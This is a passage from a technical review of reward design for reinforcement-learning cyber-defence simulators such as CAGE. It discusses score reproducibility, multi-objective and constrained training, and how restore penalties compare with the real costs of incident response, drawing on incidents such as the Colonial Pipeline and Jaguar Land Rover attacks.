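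None of these replies addresses the penalty for discarded Restores, which no one had reported before the audit. The maintainers' reason for leaving the code alone is reasonable for changes that would affect every score, but it is weaker for this fault. Penalising only the orders that the simulator accepts would not change the scores of KEEP and H-MARL, because both already wait for their agents to finish. Rice, Park and Kwasinski recommend that change, along with an error message for orders sent too early, a busy flag in the documented observation and a line for Restore in the reward tables.

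### What two scores need in common

Rice and colleagues read five sets of CAGE 4 results published from 2024 to 2026 and found that none gave enough information to compare its scores with others. They ask authors to disclose five things, and their own experiments show how much each can matter.

| What to disclose | Example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|
| Which trained weights and code, and whether the defender is the released version or a retrained one | Retraining KEEP with three random seeds gave −316.7, −218.7 and −190.0 |
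| How the defender picks actions, the seeds, the number of episodes and the kind of spread reported | KEEP scores −187.3 when it samples its actions at random from its policy, but −552.2 when it always takes the most likely one |
| What was scored, on which scenario and by what rule | KEEP's Restores are 45.6% or 71.6% correct, depending on the definition |
| Which attacker | H-MARL scores −136.4 against the standard attacker and −842.8 against Wrecker |
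| How many Restores the defender ordered and how many the simulator carried out | H-MARL scores −136.4 or −282.4 for exactly the same actions on the network |

The ground truth score that Bates and colleagues use would avoid the last problem, but it would not show how often a defender restored hosts.

A missing Restore count can make a published score impossible to interpret. The paper on HC-MARL, another hierarchical team of defenders, reports a score of −146.2 for one version. A separate table, from trials of different preferences, shows about 230 Restores per episode. With a penalty of one point each, those Restores alone would lower the score to about −230. Either the published score leaves out this penalty, as it would if the simulator ran the agents itself, or the scored runs had far fewer Restores than the trials. Rice, Park and Kwasinski hadn't asked the authors which explanation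 was correct.

When authors do publish the count, readers can recalculate the score at any price they consider realistic. If a defender orders $N$ Restores per episode and scores $S$ at the current price, its score at a price of $p$ points is

$$S_p = S - (p - 1)N$$

With a penalty of 5 points per Restore, KEEP's score would be −497 and H-MARL's −285, so the gap between them would grow from 51 points to 212. With no Restore penalty, the scores would be −110 and −99. The formula is based on the defenders' current behaviour, and either might restore less often if it trained with the higher penalty.

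## Training across several security and availability weights

Researchers can train defenders under many security and availability weights, rather than only rescoring a trained defender under a new weight. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate during training, so the operator can choose a trade-off after seeing the results of each.

The gym then returns a list of numbers at each step, called a vector reward. With one entry for security and one for availability, the return of a policy $\pi$ is also a pair:

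$$J(\pi) = \big(J_{\text{sec}}(\pi),\; J_{\text{avail}}(\pi)\big)$$

Policies scored on both security and availability can't always be ranked. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. An operator using a policy off the front could improve one objective without worsening another, while improving one objective by moving along the front always worsens another.

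### Three ways to choose a policy

Linear weighting multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, as the CAGE 2 reward does with its fixed penalties. Researchers trace a Pareto front by repeating the training with many different weights.

Chebyshev weighting starts from an ideal point $z^*$, the best value achievable on each objective separately, and looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

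$$\min_\pi \max_i \; w_i\,\big(z_i^* - J_i(\pi)\big)$$

Lexicographic ordering needs no weights. It optimises the most important objective first and uses the next one only to choose among policies that do about equally well on the first.

The methods can disagree. Suppose an operator has only these three defenders to choose from.

| Defender | Steps with a clean network | User requests that succeed |
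|---|---|---|
| A, restores constantly | 95% | 20% |
| B, hardly ever restores | 20% | 95% |
| C, restores on strong evidence | 55% | 55% |

A, B and C are all on the Pareto front. If $w$ is the weight on security and $1-w$ the weight on service, A scores $20+75w$, B scores $95-75w$ and C always scores 55. The better of A and B never scores below 57.5, so C is not optimal for any $w$.

Chebyshev weighting does find C. The ideal point is 95% on both objectives, so C falls 40 points short on each, while A and B each fall 75 points short on one. C therefore has the smallest maximum weighted shortfall for any security weight between about 0.35 and 0.65. Strict lexicographic ordering selects A if security comes first and B if service does. If the operator requires the network to be clean for at least half the steps and then maximises service, C is the best choice.

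Linear weighting is enough if only averages matter. An operator who ran A in half the episodes and B in the other half would average 57.5% on both measures, which beats C. But the network would be nearly unusable in half the episodes and nearly undefended in the rest, so an operator who cares about how each episode goes might still prefer C.

### An early front for CAGE 2

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to trace such a front in a network defence gym. Most of the team worked at Roke Manor Research, a British company, and Dstl funded the project.

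The first experiments used the CAGE 2 network and the meandering attacker, with the attacker's access to hosts as one objective and the combined penalties for Impact and restores as the other. The defender got the best possible result on the second objective every time, so there was little trade-off to study. Later experiments therefore used longer episodes of 512 steps, nine user machines instead of five, and six enterprise servers instead of three.

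They also added a measure of user access called "sign of life". At each step, a green agent picks a random machine from part of the network, and blue earns a point for every port (a numbered entrance to a service) that the green agent can reach on it. Blue can start extra services during an episode, which opens more ports, and restoring the machine closes them.

The resulting game had a security objective, which was the ordinary CAGE 2 reward including the one-point restore penalty, and a sign-of-life objective. A restore therefore counted against blue in both.

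Sign of life is a questionable measure of user access. In CAGE 2, blue can start only decoy services, which no user wants, so the measure probably rewards blue for adding decoys. A defender could raise its access score this way without reducing how often it interrupts users.

The algorithm was a version of PPO that estimates future reward separately for each objective and combines the estimates, using the chosen weights, only when it updates the policy. In a preliminary test, it trained about 30% faster than ordinary PPO and ended with about 17% more reward, averaged over ten runs. Because the two objectives had equal weights, their sum ranked policies in the same order as the ordinary reward. The gain therefore came from easier learning rather than a different goal.

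O'Driscoll and colleagues then varied the weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, trained a policy for each of the eleven combinations and evaluated each policy over 1,000 episodes. The paper's appendix lists eleven unlabelled pairs of returns, which appear to be in the same order as the weightings. The table shows six of these pairs.

| Weight on user access | Security return | Sign-of-life return |
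|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

With access weights from 0 to 0.2, the policies perform similarly. Between 0.3 and 0.6, user access rises considerably while security falls fairly slowly. Beyond 0.6, the defender gives up a lot of security for very little extra access. When the defender ignores security entirely, the red agent reaches the operational server and performs Impact.

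O'Driscoll and colleagues describe the security loss in the middle of the weight range as minimal. It is small compared with the collapse at the far end, but the loss at a weight of 0.6 is still 69% larger than at 0, in exchange for about twice the access. An operator with sensitive data on the servers might not consider that increase minimal.

The individual points are less reliable than the overall shape. The policy trained with an access weight of 0.4 did worse on both objectives than the one trained with 0.3, so it isn't on the front. The policy trained with equal weights scored about 1,394 on its own weighted sum, while the one trained with a weight of 0.6 would have scored 1,829 on the same sum. Training evidently didn't always find the best policy for the weights it was given, though discounting of later rewards during training could explain part of the mismatch. The 1,000 evaluations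 measure how much a finished policy's results vary between episodes, but not how much the policy would differ if it were retrained with the same weights.

Chebyshev weighting gave a similar front, with more policies clustered at the extremes and a few with marginally higher returns. O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried lexicographic training, which ran slowly and had not matched the weighted version's returns by the time they submitted the paper. They suggest that it may be better suited to enforcing limits, because returns on the top-priority objective varied little.

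An operator with a set of trained policies can also switch between them during an incident. In one demonstration, the defender switched at step 256 from the policy that considers only security to the one that considers only access, and in another it made the reverse switch. The trend in the returns changed after each switch. O'Driscoll and colleagues propose a controller that would choose between policies using intelligence about likely attacks and users' current needs.

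### One network for the whole front

Training a separate policy for every combination of weights takes longer as objectives are added. Weights in steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Each policy took about four hours to train, so a four-objective front would take roughly 1,100 hours on the same machine.

A Pareto-conditioned network is designed to avoid this by learning the whole front at once. It receives the usual observation, a target return for each objective and the number of steps left. During training, it learns which actions accompanied which final returns. The operator can then set these targets, for example a security return of −1,159 and a sign-of-life return of 4,817, and the network chooses the actions it associates with them.

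O'Driscoll and colleagues trained a single network for 10 million steps, which took 48 hours. Training the eleven separate policies took about 44 hours in total, so the single network saved no time with only two objectives. The researchers then gave the network the average returns of each of the eleven policies as targets and ran 1,000 evaluations per target.

The network typically produced the same returns whatever the researchers requested, and results varied widely between episodes. User access was usually higher than requested and security usually lower. O'Driscoll and colleagues attribute this to the random behaviour of both the attacker and the user. If a careless defender gets a high return because the attacker happened to be slow, the network learns to associate careless actions with high returns. They conclude that separately trained policies work best for now.

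### Capping restores and learning the price

An operator may find it easier to state a limit than a weight. Constrained training maximises the security return while keeping a cost, such as the number of restores, below a cap $B$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B$$

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to solve this, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

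$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - B\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the policy exceeds the cap and falls when it stays below. If the cap limits the number of restores, $\lambda$ is the number of reward points deducted for each restore, and training determines its value.

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, applies this to CAGE 4. His limits per 500-step episode are 50 restores, 10 restores of hosts when no alert is visible, and 20 firewall changes. After each batch of episodes, the price for each limit changes by

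$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + 0.01\,(\hat{J}_c - B)\big)$$

where $\hat{J}_c$ is the average cost in that batch. A batch that averaged 355 restores would raise the price by about 3 points, and one that averaged 30 would lower it by 0.2.

Silva trained each defender for 200 episodes with each of three random seeds. The table compares a defender without limits, the same design with limits, and a version that also estimates the risk of very bad episodes and predicts how compromises will spread.

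| Defender | Restores per episode | Episodes over the limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 355.4 | 100% |
| Limits | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Limits and risk estimates | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The last row shows that a defender can meet a cap of 50 on average and still exceed 50 in about one episode in seven.

The learned multiplier may not be the main cause of these reductions. Silva's limited defenders also have a shield, a fixed rule that blocks any action counted against a limit that the defender has used up. The limited defender stopped at 15.5 restores, below the roughly 50 that the shield alone would allow, which might show that the multiplier worked. However, the shield also blocks further restores without a visible alert after the tenth, and that rule could account for the low total by itself. Training one defender with only the multiplier and another with only the shield would separate the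 two effects.

The comparison also understates how well unconstrained training can do. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP for 2,000 episodes, ten times as many as Silva used, and it was still improving. Even without a cap, fully trained defenders restore much less than Silva's baseline. H-MARL orders about 37 restores per episode, which is within Silva's limit on average, but KEEP orders 77, which is not. Silva's cost formula also counts every Restore an agent submits, even when the agent is busy, so the simulator may have discarded some of the 355.

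These restore counts also need to be read alongside the security return. Silva calls his limits stress-test thresholds for the simulator and says a real organisation would set its own from its service agreements, change-approval rules and analysts' capacity.

A multiplier only discourages violations, which is a good reason to include a shield, a rule that overrides unsafe actions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a learned multiplier with such a rule on standard control problems. In the pendulum-balancing task, the override prevented every violation by design. The best version trained with a multiplier still broke the limit 8% of the time, and the final version 43% of the time, with very large differences between training runs.

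The multiplier also has the same limitation as linear weighting, since it combines the objectives in a weighted sum. If the three defenders in the earlier example must keep the network clean for at least 50% of steps on average, the best average comes from using A in 40% of episodes and B in the other 60%, so the method would not settle on C. This mix meets the requirement exactly and serves 65% of requests. An operator who wants the requirement to hold in every episode has to specify it per episode.

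### Operator preferences in HC-MARL

HC-MARL, a team of defenders for CAGE 4, lets a commander influence trained agents without retraining them. *HC-MARL* (2026), the preprint that introduced it, describes a hierarchy in which each agent guides those below it with eight numbers that set the priority of different types of action. An agent's neural network assigns a weight to each of its 82 possible actions, and the guidance then multiplies those weights. If the commander halves the number for Restore, the weights of all the agent's restore actions halve.

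The agent then combines the result with a mask based on expert knowledge. The mask favours an immediate Remove or Restore once the agent detects that an attacker has gained privileges on a host.

The journal version of the paper tests this by setting the top-level guidance by hand. Rice and colleagues report from its tables that there were 232.5 restores per episode with no preference and 227.4 to 231.1 under three different preferences. The largest change is about five restores, or 2%, which could easily be chance variation between episodes.

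On this evidence, the preferences hardly changed how often the agents restored machines. Each restore takes five steps, so 232 restores take up about a third of the time available to the seven agents that carry out the actions, whichever preference the commander has. The guidance may have had more effect on other actions, such as decoys, and a preference unrelated to restoring wouldn't be expected to change how often the agents did it.

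The expert mask is a plausible reason for the small effect. Without it, the same design scores −388.5, which is 242 points worse, so the agents rely on it. If the mask calls for a Restore whenever an alert suggests a serious compromise, a commander's multiplier may be too weak to change the decision. Running the same preferences without the mask would test this.

Changing the training reward had a clearer effect. The preprint reports that when agents received small bonuses for analysing hosts, placing decoys and removing attackers, they used Analyse and decoys more often, and average reward rose by about 30%.

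The preference trials report no rewards, so an operator couldn't tell how much any of the preferences reduces security. The published score of −146.2 doesn't settle this, because Rice and colleagues couldn't tell whether it includes the Restore charge. HC-MARL also puts seven agents in a scenario designed for five, so its score is hard to compare with those of other defenders.

### Who should choose the weights

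One objection to all these methods is that somebody still has to choose a trade-off. An operator can see from a Pareto front how much user access is available at each level of security, but not how much security is worth giving up for more access. Designers who can't justify one set of weights are arguably just leaving the choice to someone who knows less about the simulator.

O'Driscoll and colleagues argue for training across several weights because a fixed sum of penalties settles the trade-off between security and availability in advance and gives the user no way to change it. The operator is also the better person to decide, because they know what each server is for and have to answer for an outage or a breach. A hospital and a software company could reasonably choose different points on the same Pareto front.

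Choosing from a front also requires less precision than setting a weight. Of the eleven policies in O'Driscoll and colleagues' experiment, the one trained with an access weight of 0.6 is best for anyone who values a reachable port at about 0.33 to 1.63 security points. Two operators whose valuations differed by a factor of four could therefore choose the same defender. A designer who set a weight without seeing the front could not know how little its exact value mattered.

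The objection still applies within each objective. The security axis of that front is the CAGE 2 reward, so the operator can trade security against access but can't change how many infected laptops count as much as one Impact, or remove the flat penalty for a restore. Splitting the axis into separate objectives would give the operator those choices too, but the number of policies to train would grow quickly, and few people could compare hundreds of them.

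The operator also needs measures that mean something outside the simulator. Few managers could say what a reachable port on a random machine is worth, but a cap on restores resembles the limits organisations already put on maintenance. The cap alone may not show how much it lowers the defender's score, though. If training ends with a multiplier of 8 on restores, the defender is skipping restores that would each have saved nearly 8 points. Publishing the final multiplier beside the cap would let the operator decide whether the cap is too strict.

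## Weights compared with what response costs real organisations

A designer who wants reward weights that operators would find realistic could start with incident responders, who already weigh an intrusion against the disruption of stopping it. Their guidance covers many factors to consider, but it doesn't quantify the trade-offs between them.

### Containment and continuity in official guidance

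In 2025 the US standards agency NIST replaced its 2012 incident-handling handbook with Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*. The new publication recommends ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the asset is, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker is and how easily the organisation can recover. It also recommends that responders consider the operational disruption of recovery before starting it, and weigh safety, privacy and reputation alongside security. NIST lets each organisation choose its own factors and gives no numbers for any of them.

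NIST also suggests considering how long a containment measure will last. An emergency workaround might have to end within hours and a temporary one within two weeks, while other measures are permanent. CAGE 4's penalties for a blocked link reflect this distinction, but Yawning Titan's fixed penalty for isolation doesn't.

Restoring a machine takes more work in practice than in the gyms. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise, fixing the root cause before the machine returns to production, and confirming with its owner that it works. Against a very sophisticated attacker, the organisation may have to replace the hardware. In CAGE 2, Restore leaves the original weakness in place, so red can use it again on the next step. This is partly why constant restoring can be a good strategy in a simulator, whereas a real team would look for the weakness after restoring the same server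 several times.

A hasty reset can also destroy evidence. The Department for Education's *Containment*, guidance for English schools and colleges, advises a "prompt but measured" response because acting too quickly can lose forensic evidence or shut down services unnecessarily. NIST warns that a superficial search for other affected machines may let an incident continue undetected elsewhere. Evidence therefore has practical value to the defender, but none of the rewards described so far deducts points for losing it.

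PwC's *What should you do within the first 24 hours of a disruptive cyber attack* urges organisations not to hold back, arguing that relaxing a restrictive control later is easier than introducing a new one. This is good advice for a firewall rule, which takes minutes to reverse, but weaker for shutting down a factory that needs weeks to restart. PwC is also writing about attacks that have already caused disruption, when an intruder is almost certainly present and even an expensive response can be worthwhile. Its advice is therefore compatible with caution about ambiguous alerts.

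The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published new guidance on disruptive attacks in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*, it advises organisations to take swift defensive action and control communications, then restore "minimum viable operations", with temporary workarounds if necessary, and finally recover fully. Minimum viable operations resemble the service floor in CyberBattleSim. Losing a service the organisation needs to function is much worse than losing one it can manage without for a week, and a penalty that rises evenly with each failed request doesn't reflect this difference.

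### Who decides

NIST recommends that organisations write down who is responsible for each part of the response and give those people the authority to act. It distinguishes escalating an incident, which means adding resources or time, from elevating it to more senior managers. The NCSC advises chief executives, in guidance reprinted in Cyber Exchange's *Responding to a cyber incident*, to explain to senior decision-makers how technical problems affect them. Outside experts advise but don't make the key decisions. The Department for Education wants a member of the school's senior leadership involved in containment alongside IT support.

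NIST suggests that organisations consider letting security tools automatically quarantine malware, move an infected machine to an isolated repair network or halt an infected container (a packaged application), while still allowing staff to choose actions by hand. Each of these examples affects at most one machine. An organisation could follow that pattern by letting an agent reset laptops and requiring a person to approve anything that stops production.

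Gyms usually make no such distinction. The blue agent in CAGE 4 needs no more approval to cut off a whole zone than to delete a malicious process, and only the reward restrains it. Whoever wrote the reward has in effect made a decision that the guidance assigns to the organisation's leaders.

### Shutdowns and a missed alarm

Public incidents show how expensive a defender's own response can be. On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on its business network. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee the following month that staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline within about an hour to keep the malware from reaching the pipeline's control systems. The company restarted the pipeline on 12 May. It had paid the attackers 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and US authorities later recovered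 most of the coins.

The pipeline normally moved about 2.5 million barrels a day, so a five-day stop held up roughly 12 million barrels. US agencies said in the days after the attack that they had no indication the intruders had reached the control systems. Staff had to decide without knowing this, so it doesn't make the shutdown a mistake. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, partly because it believed poor planning for a manual restart had contributed to the disruption. The cost of a shutdown depends heavily on how well the organisation has rehearsed the restart. The NCSC's chief technology officer for economy and society recommends practising it.

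Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its own systems at the start of September 2025 to limit a cyber attack, and began a phased return to production on 8 October. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) groups the attack with those on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. Together, the three attacks stopped production lines and emptied supermarket shelves. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the financial effects of cyber attacks, estimated that the JLR incident cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR reported £196 million of exceptional costs for the quarter, excluding lost sales.

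None of these figures is the cost of the shutdown alone. If JLR had left its systems running, the attackers might have stopped production anyway and done more damage. To set a restore penalty from such an incident, a designer would need to know the loss both with and without the shutdown, but can observe only one.

The 2013 breach of the US retailer Target shows how expensive it can be to do too little. Late that year, Target's security software raised alerts as intruders installed malware for copying stolen card data out of the network. A Senate committee's staff concluded in 2014 that the company appeared to have missed these warnings. It acted only after the Justice Department contacted it in mid-December, by which time the thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers. Target later put its costs at $292 million before insurance. If a prompt response would have prevented all of that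 loss, an interruption costing $10 million would have been worthwhile if the probability of a real intrusion was above about 3.4%.

Incidents like these are a biased sample for setting weights, because a company that resets a laptop in time and loses nothing seldom makes the news, and neither does one that wipes fifty healthy machines after a false alarm. Internal records would be more useful. NIST notes that a standard method of calculating risk helps an organisation compare the estimated and actual impact of its incidents, which would let it correct its estimates over time. The organisation's business continuity planners already estimate what an outage would cost, and NIST recommends involving them. Severity scales, such as those in the *Cybersecurity Incident Management Guide* (2025) from CREST, a professional body for security firms, can sort incidents into levels, but each level still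 needs a cost before it can be used as a weight.

### Two hosts and one Restore price

Such estimates would change the restore threshold, which is the cost of a restore divided by the loss it would avert. The two hosts below are invented examples, and their costs could be in any currency.

| Invented host | Cost of the outage | Loss averted if red is there | Restore above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
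| Production controller | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

At a 10% chance of intrusion, restoring the laptop costs 100 and averts an expected loss of 200, so an ambiguous alert might justify it. Restoring the controller costs 50,000 and averts an expected loss of 10,000, so a defender should investigate it until an intrusion is more likely than not.

Now suppose a gym keeps the correct losses for the two intrusions but charges the same price for every Restore, as CAGE 2 does.

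| Flat price of a Restore | Threshold for the laptop | Threshold for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 50,000 | Never restore | 50% |

A flat reset penalty cannot set the right threshold for both the laptop and the controller. The controller's threshold should be ten times the laptop's, but under any flat penalty it is one fiftieth as high, because the controller is the more valuable machine. An agent trained on this reward would therefore reset the controller on very little suspicion.

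A designer could instead correct the thresholds by changing the losses. With a Restore penalty of 1, a loss of 20 for the laptop and 2 for the controller gives thresholds of 5% and 50%. But the reward then treats a compromised laptop as ten times worse than a compromised controller. Suppose each machine has a 60% chance of being compromised and blue can restore only one. In the original costs, restoring the controller saves a net 10,000 and restoring the laptop saves 1,100. Under the adjusted reward, restoring the laptop is worth 11 points and restoring the controller 0.2, so blue would wrongly choose the laptop.

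Separate Restore penalties for each machine solve this, and they are easy to add to a simulator. At one point per 100 units of cost, the penalty would be 1 point for restoring the laptop and 500 for restoring the controller. Training on these penalties might be harder, since Bates and colleagues found in 2023 experiments on CAGE 2 that rescaling the penalties alone could ruin a defender. A designer might therefore train defenders on simpler penalties and use the realistic ones to compare them afterwards.

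Not every price needs to be accurate. If the laptop's outage costs twice the estimate, its threshold rises from 5% to 10%, which would change few decisions if most alerts are either nearly worthless or nearly conclusive. The same error for the controller raises its threshold to 100%, so blue should never restore it. An organisation short of time could use a rough figure for all its laptops and estimate the cost of a few critical machines carefully.

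Costs also change with the time of day. If resetting the controller costs only 5,000 overnight, when the production line is stopped, the threshold falls to 5%. A defender that estimates a 20% chance of intrusion in the afternoon should therefore wait until the line stops before resetting the controller, as long as the attacker is unlikely to do much before then.

A narrower action can also make a full restore unnecessary. British defence researchers trained an agent to give first aid to systems in the field, and tried it against a real attack on a physical testbed of sensors, servers and a small robot. The agent blocked the specific connections the attacker was using between infected machines and their targets. If such a block cost 2,000 on the invented controller and averted 60,000 of the 100,000 loss, it would be worthwhile above a suspicion of 3.3%. A restore would avert the remaining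 40,000 but cost 48,000 more, so it would never be the better choice during working hours. A gym that offers only Restore leaves out the option of blocking connections.

### Judgments that loss data cannot settle

Even an organisation with perfect records would have to decide how much it values confidentiality relative to availability, and the two kinds of loss develop differently over time. A stopped service causes harm until it returns, so restoring it late still helps. Restoring a server after a thief has copied its customer database doesn't undo the theft. Responding to data theft therefore helps most at the start, but CAGE 2 deducts the same amount for every step that red remains.

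Sectors rank these harms differently. The Department for Education prioritises safeguarding systems, learning platforms and school administration databases. The Local Government Association advises councils to decide which services are safe to leave running, and warns that cloud-hosted email or telephones may appear unaffected even when attackers have compromised their accounts. A council that keeps its telephones running for people who need urgent help might accept a risk to confidentiality that a law firm would refuse. On a factory floor, a reset may also create a physical danger, which neither of the invented weights includes.

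The threshold formula also assumes that only the average loss matters. At a suspicion of 40%, leaving the controller alone costs 40,000 on average, less than the 50,000 for restoring it, but carries a 40% chance of losing 100,000. A small manufacturer that would go bankrupt after losing 80,000 should restore the controller anyway, while a large one with many factories could reasonably wait. The two companies would need different weights even if their machines were identical.

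The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The JLR incident affected suppliers and dealers, who had no say in JLR's decision. Suppose stopping the invented controller costs the company's suppliers another 30,000. Counting their loss raises the threshold from 50% to 80%. If an attack that spread unchecked would also cost the suppliers 100,000, the threshold falls to 40%. Counting outsiders' losses can favour either caution or action, because outsiders lose from both the outage and the intrusion. A company has little commercial reason to count either loss, but a regulator may want it to count both.

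### Practitioners' advice to gym designers

The 2026 guidance by Hicks and colleagues is the most direct attempt to connect rewards with operations. It came from an online workshop in November 2025 for people in universities, industry and government who had worked on reinforcement learning for cyber defence. The three sessions covered the security limitations of existing gyms, then modelling and testing, then best practice and open problems. Participants wrote answers to set questions on a shared whiteboard before discussing them. The organisers then looked for recurring themes in the whiteboard and their notes, and invited participants to add to the paper.

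The workshop was a reasonable way to collect experience that rarely reaches research papers, but it offers expert opinion rather than a test of which rewards work. It kept contributions anonymous to let people speak freely, so readers can't tell how many participants agreed with a particular recommendation.

Hicks and colleagues recommend that designers start with the organisation's requirements, such as keeping user data highly available, and only then write a reward. Designers should justify and document their choices so that the reward reflects operational needs. When they evaluate a defender, they should look beyond its average reward to where in the network it acts and which hosts attackers reach. The published CAGE weights would only partly meet this standard because their sizes remain unexplained. The guidance doesn't include a method for choosing those sizes.

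British defence projects have tried two ways of including operational cost. One project trained defenders for a convoy of mostly driverless military vehicles and scored them only on deliveries.

| Vehicle's arrival | With cargo | Without cargo |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 5 | 2 |
| Late | 4 | 2 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The table has no separate penalty for defensive actions, but a response that delays a loaded vehicle loses 1 point. If an undetected attack would stop the vehicle from arriving, the defender should accept the delay whenever it believes an attack is more than 20% likely. If the attack would only make the vehicle lose its cargo, the threshold is 33%. An army officer could dispute these thresholds without knowing reinforcement learning. The researchers considered the scores fairly abstract and planned to refine them with military users. They also acknowledged that scoring only the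 mission's outcome makes learning harder, because the agent gets little feedback along the way.

The other project trained agents to defend a simulated control system for a ship's propulsion and chilled water. The agents could contain, clean or recover a machine, and the researchers found that penalising actions sped up learning when the main reward was only for winning or losing. Penalties chosen to speed up learning might match how much a commander values keeping the engines running, but nothing in the method ensures that they do.

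### The case against leaving out prices

Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse rewards where possible, to avoid imposing arbitrary trade-offs. As evidence, they cite two papers by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis. Bates and Hicks also co-wrote the guidance. The experiments in those papers showed that sparse rewards can train defenders that keep more machines clean, but they didn't show that sparse rewards avoid these trade-offs.

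The sparse positive reward has no penalty for a Restore, so any suspicion above 0% would justify resetting the hypothetical controller and stopping production. At 1% suspicion, that would mean spending 50,000 to avert an expected loss of 1,000. Leaving out the penalty sets the cost of stopping a production line at zero, a figure no operator would choose.

A sparse reward could cover both security and service by giving blue a point only when every host is clean and every service is running. Constant restoring would then score nothing, so blue would have no incentive to do it. The reward would still set an exchange rate between compromise and outage. If red would otherwise stay for 20 steps and a Restore takes a service down for one, blue should restore a host when the probability that it is compromised exceeds 5%. That threshold happens to be right for the invented laptop but is far too low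 for the controller, because the reward treats an outage on either machine as equally bad.

A reward that counts only essential services would capture some of the difference in what disruption costs from one machine to another. Blue could reset laptops without penalty but would lose a point whenever it interrupted the controller. Somebody would have to decide which services were essential, but an organisation that has planned its minimum viable operations already has such a list. The best argument for this kind of sparse reward is that listing essential services is easier than putting a price on every machine.

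Defenders trained on sparse rewards can still do well on measures those rewards leave out, such as the cost of restores. As an illustration, a restore might cost 100 on a user machine, 5,000 on an enterprise server and 50,000 on the operational server. The first and last figures come from the two invented hosts, and the middle one is also made up. With the restore counts from Bates and colleagues' MiniCAGE experiments, restores would cost about 41,000 per episode for defenders trained on the sparse positive reward and about 884,000 for those trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward. The sparse defenders allowed a quarter of an Impact more per episode. Leaving aside the other break-ins, each Impact would have to cost more than about 3.4 million for the standard defenders to cost less overall.

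The sparse reward gave those defenders no reason to avoid resetting the servers. They mostly reset user machines because red entered through one. If red had entered through the production controller, the same reward would have favoured resetting the controller just as often.
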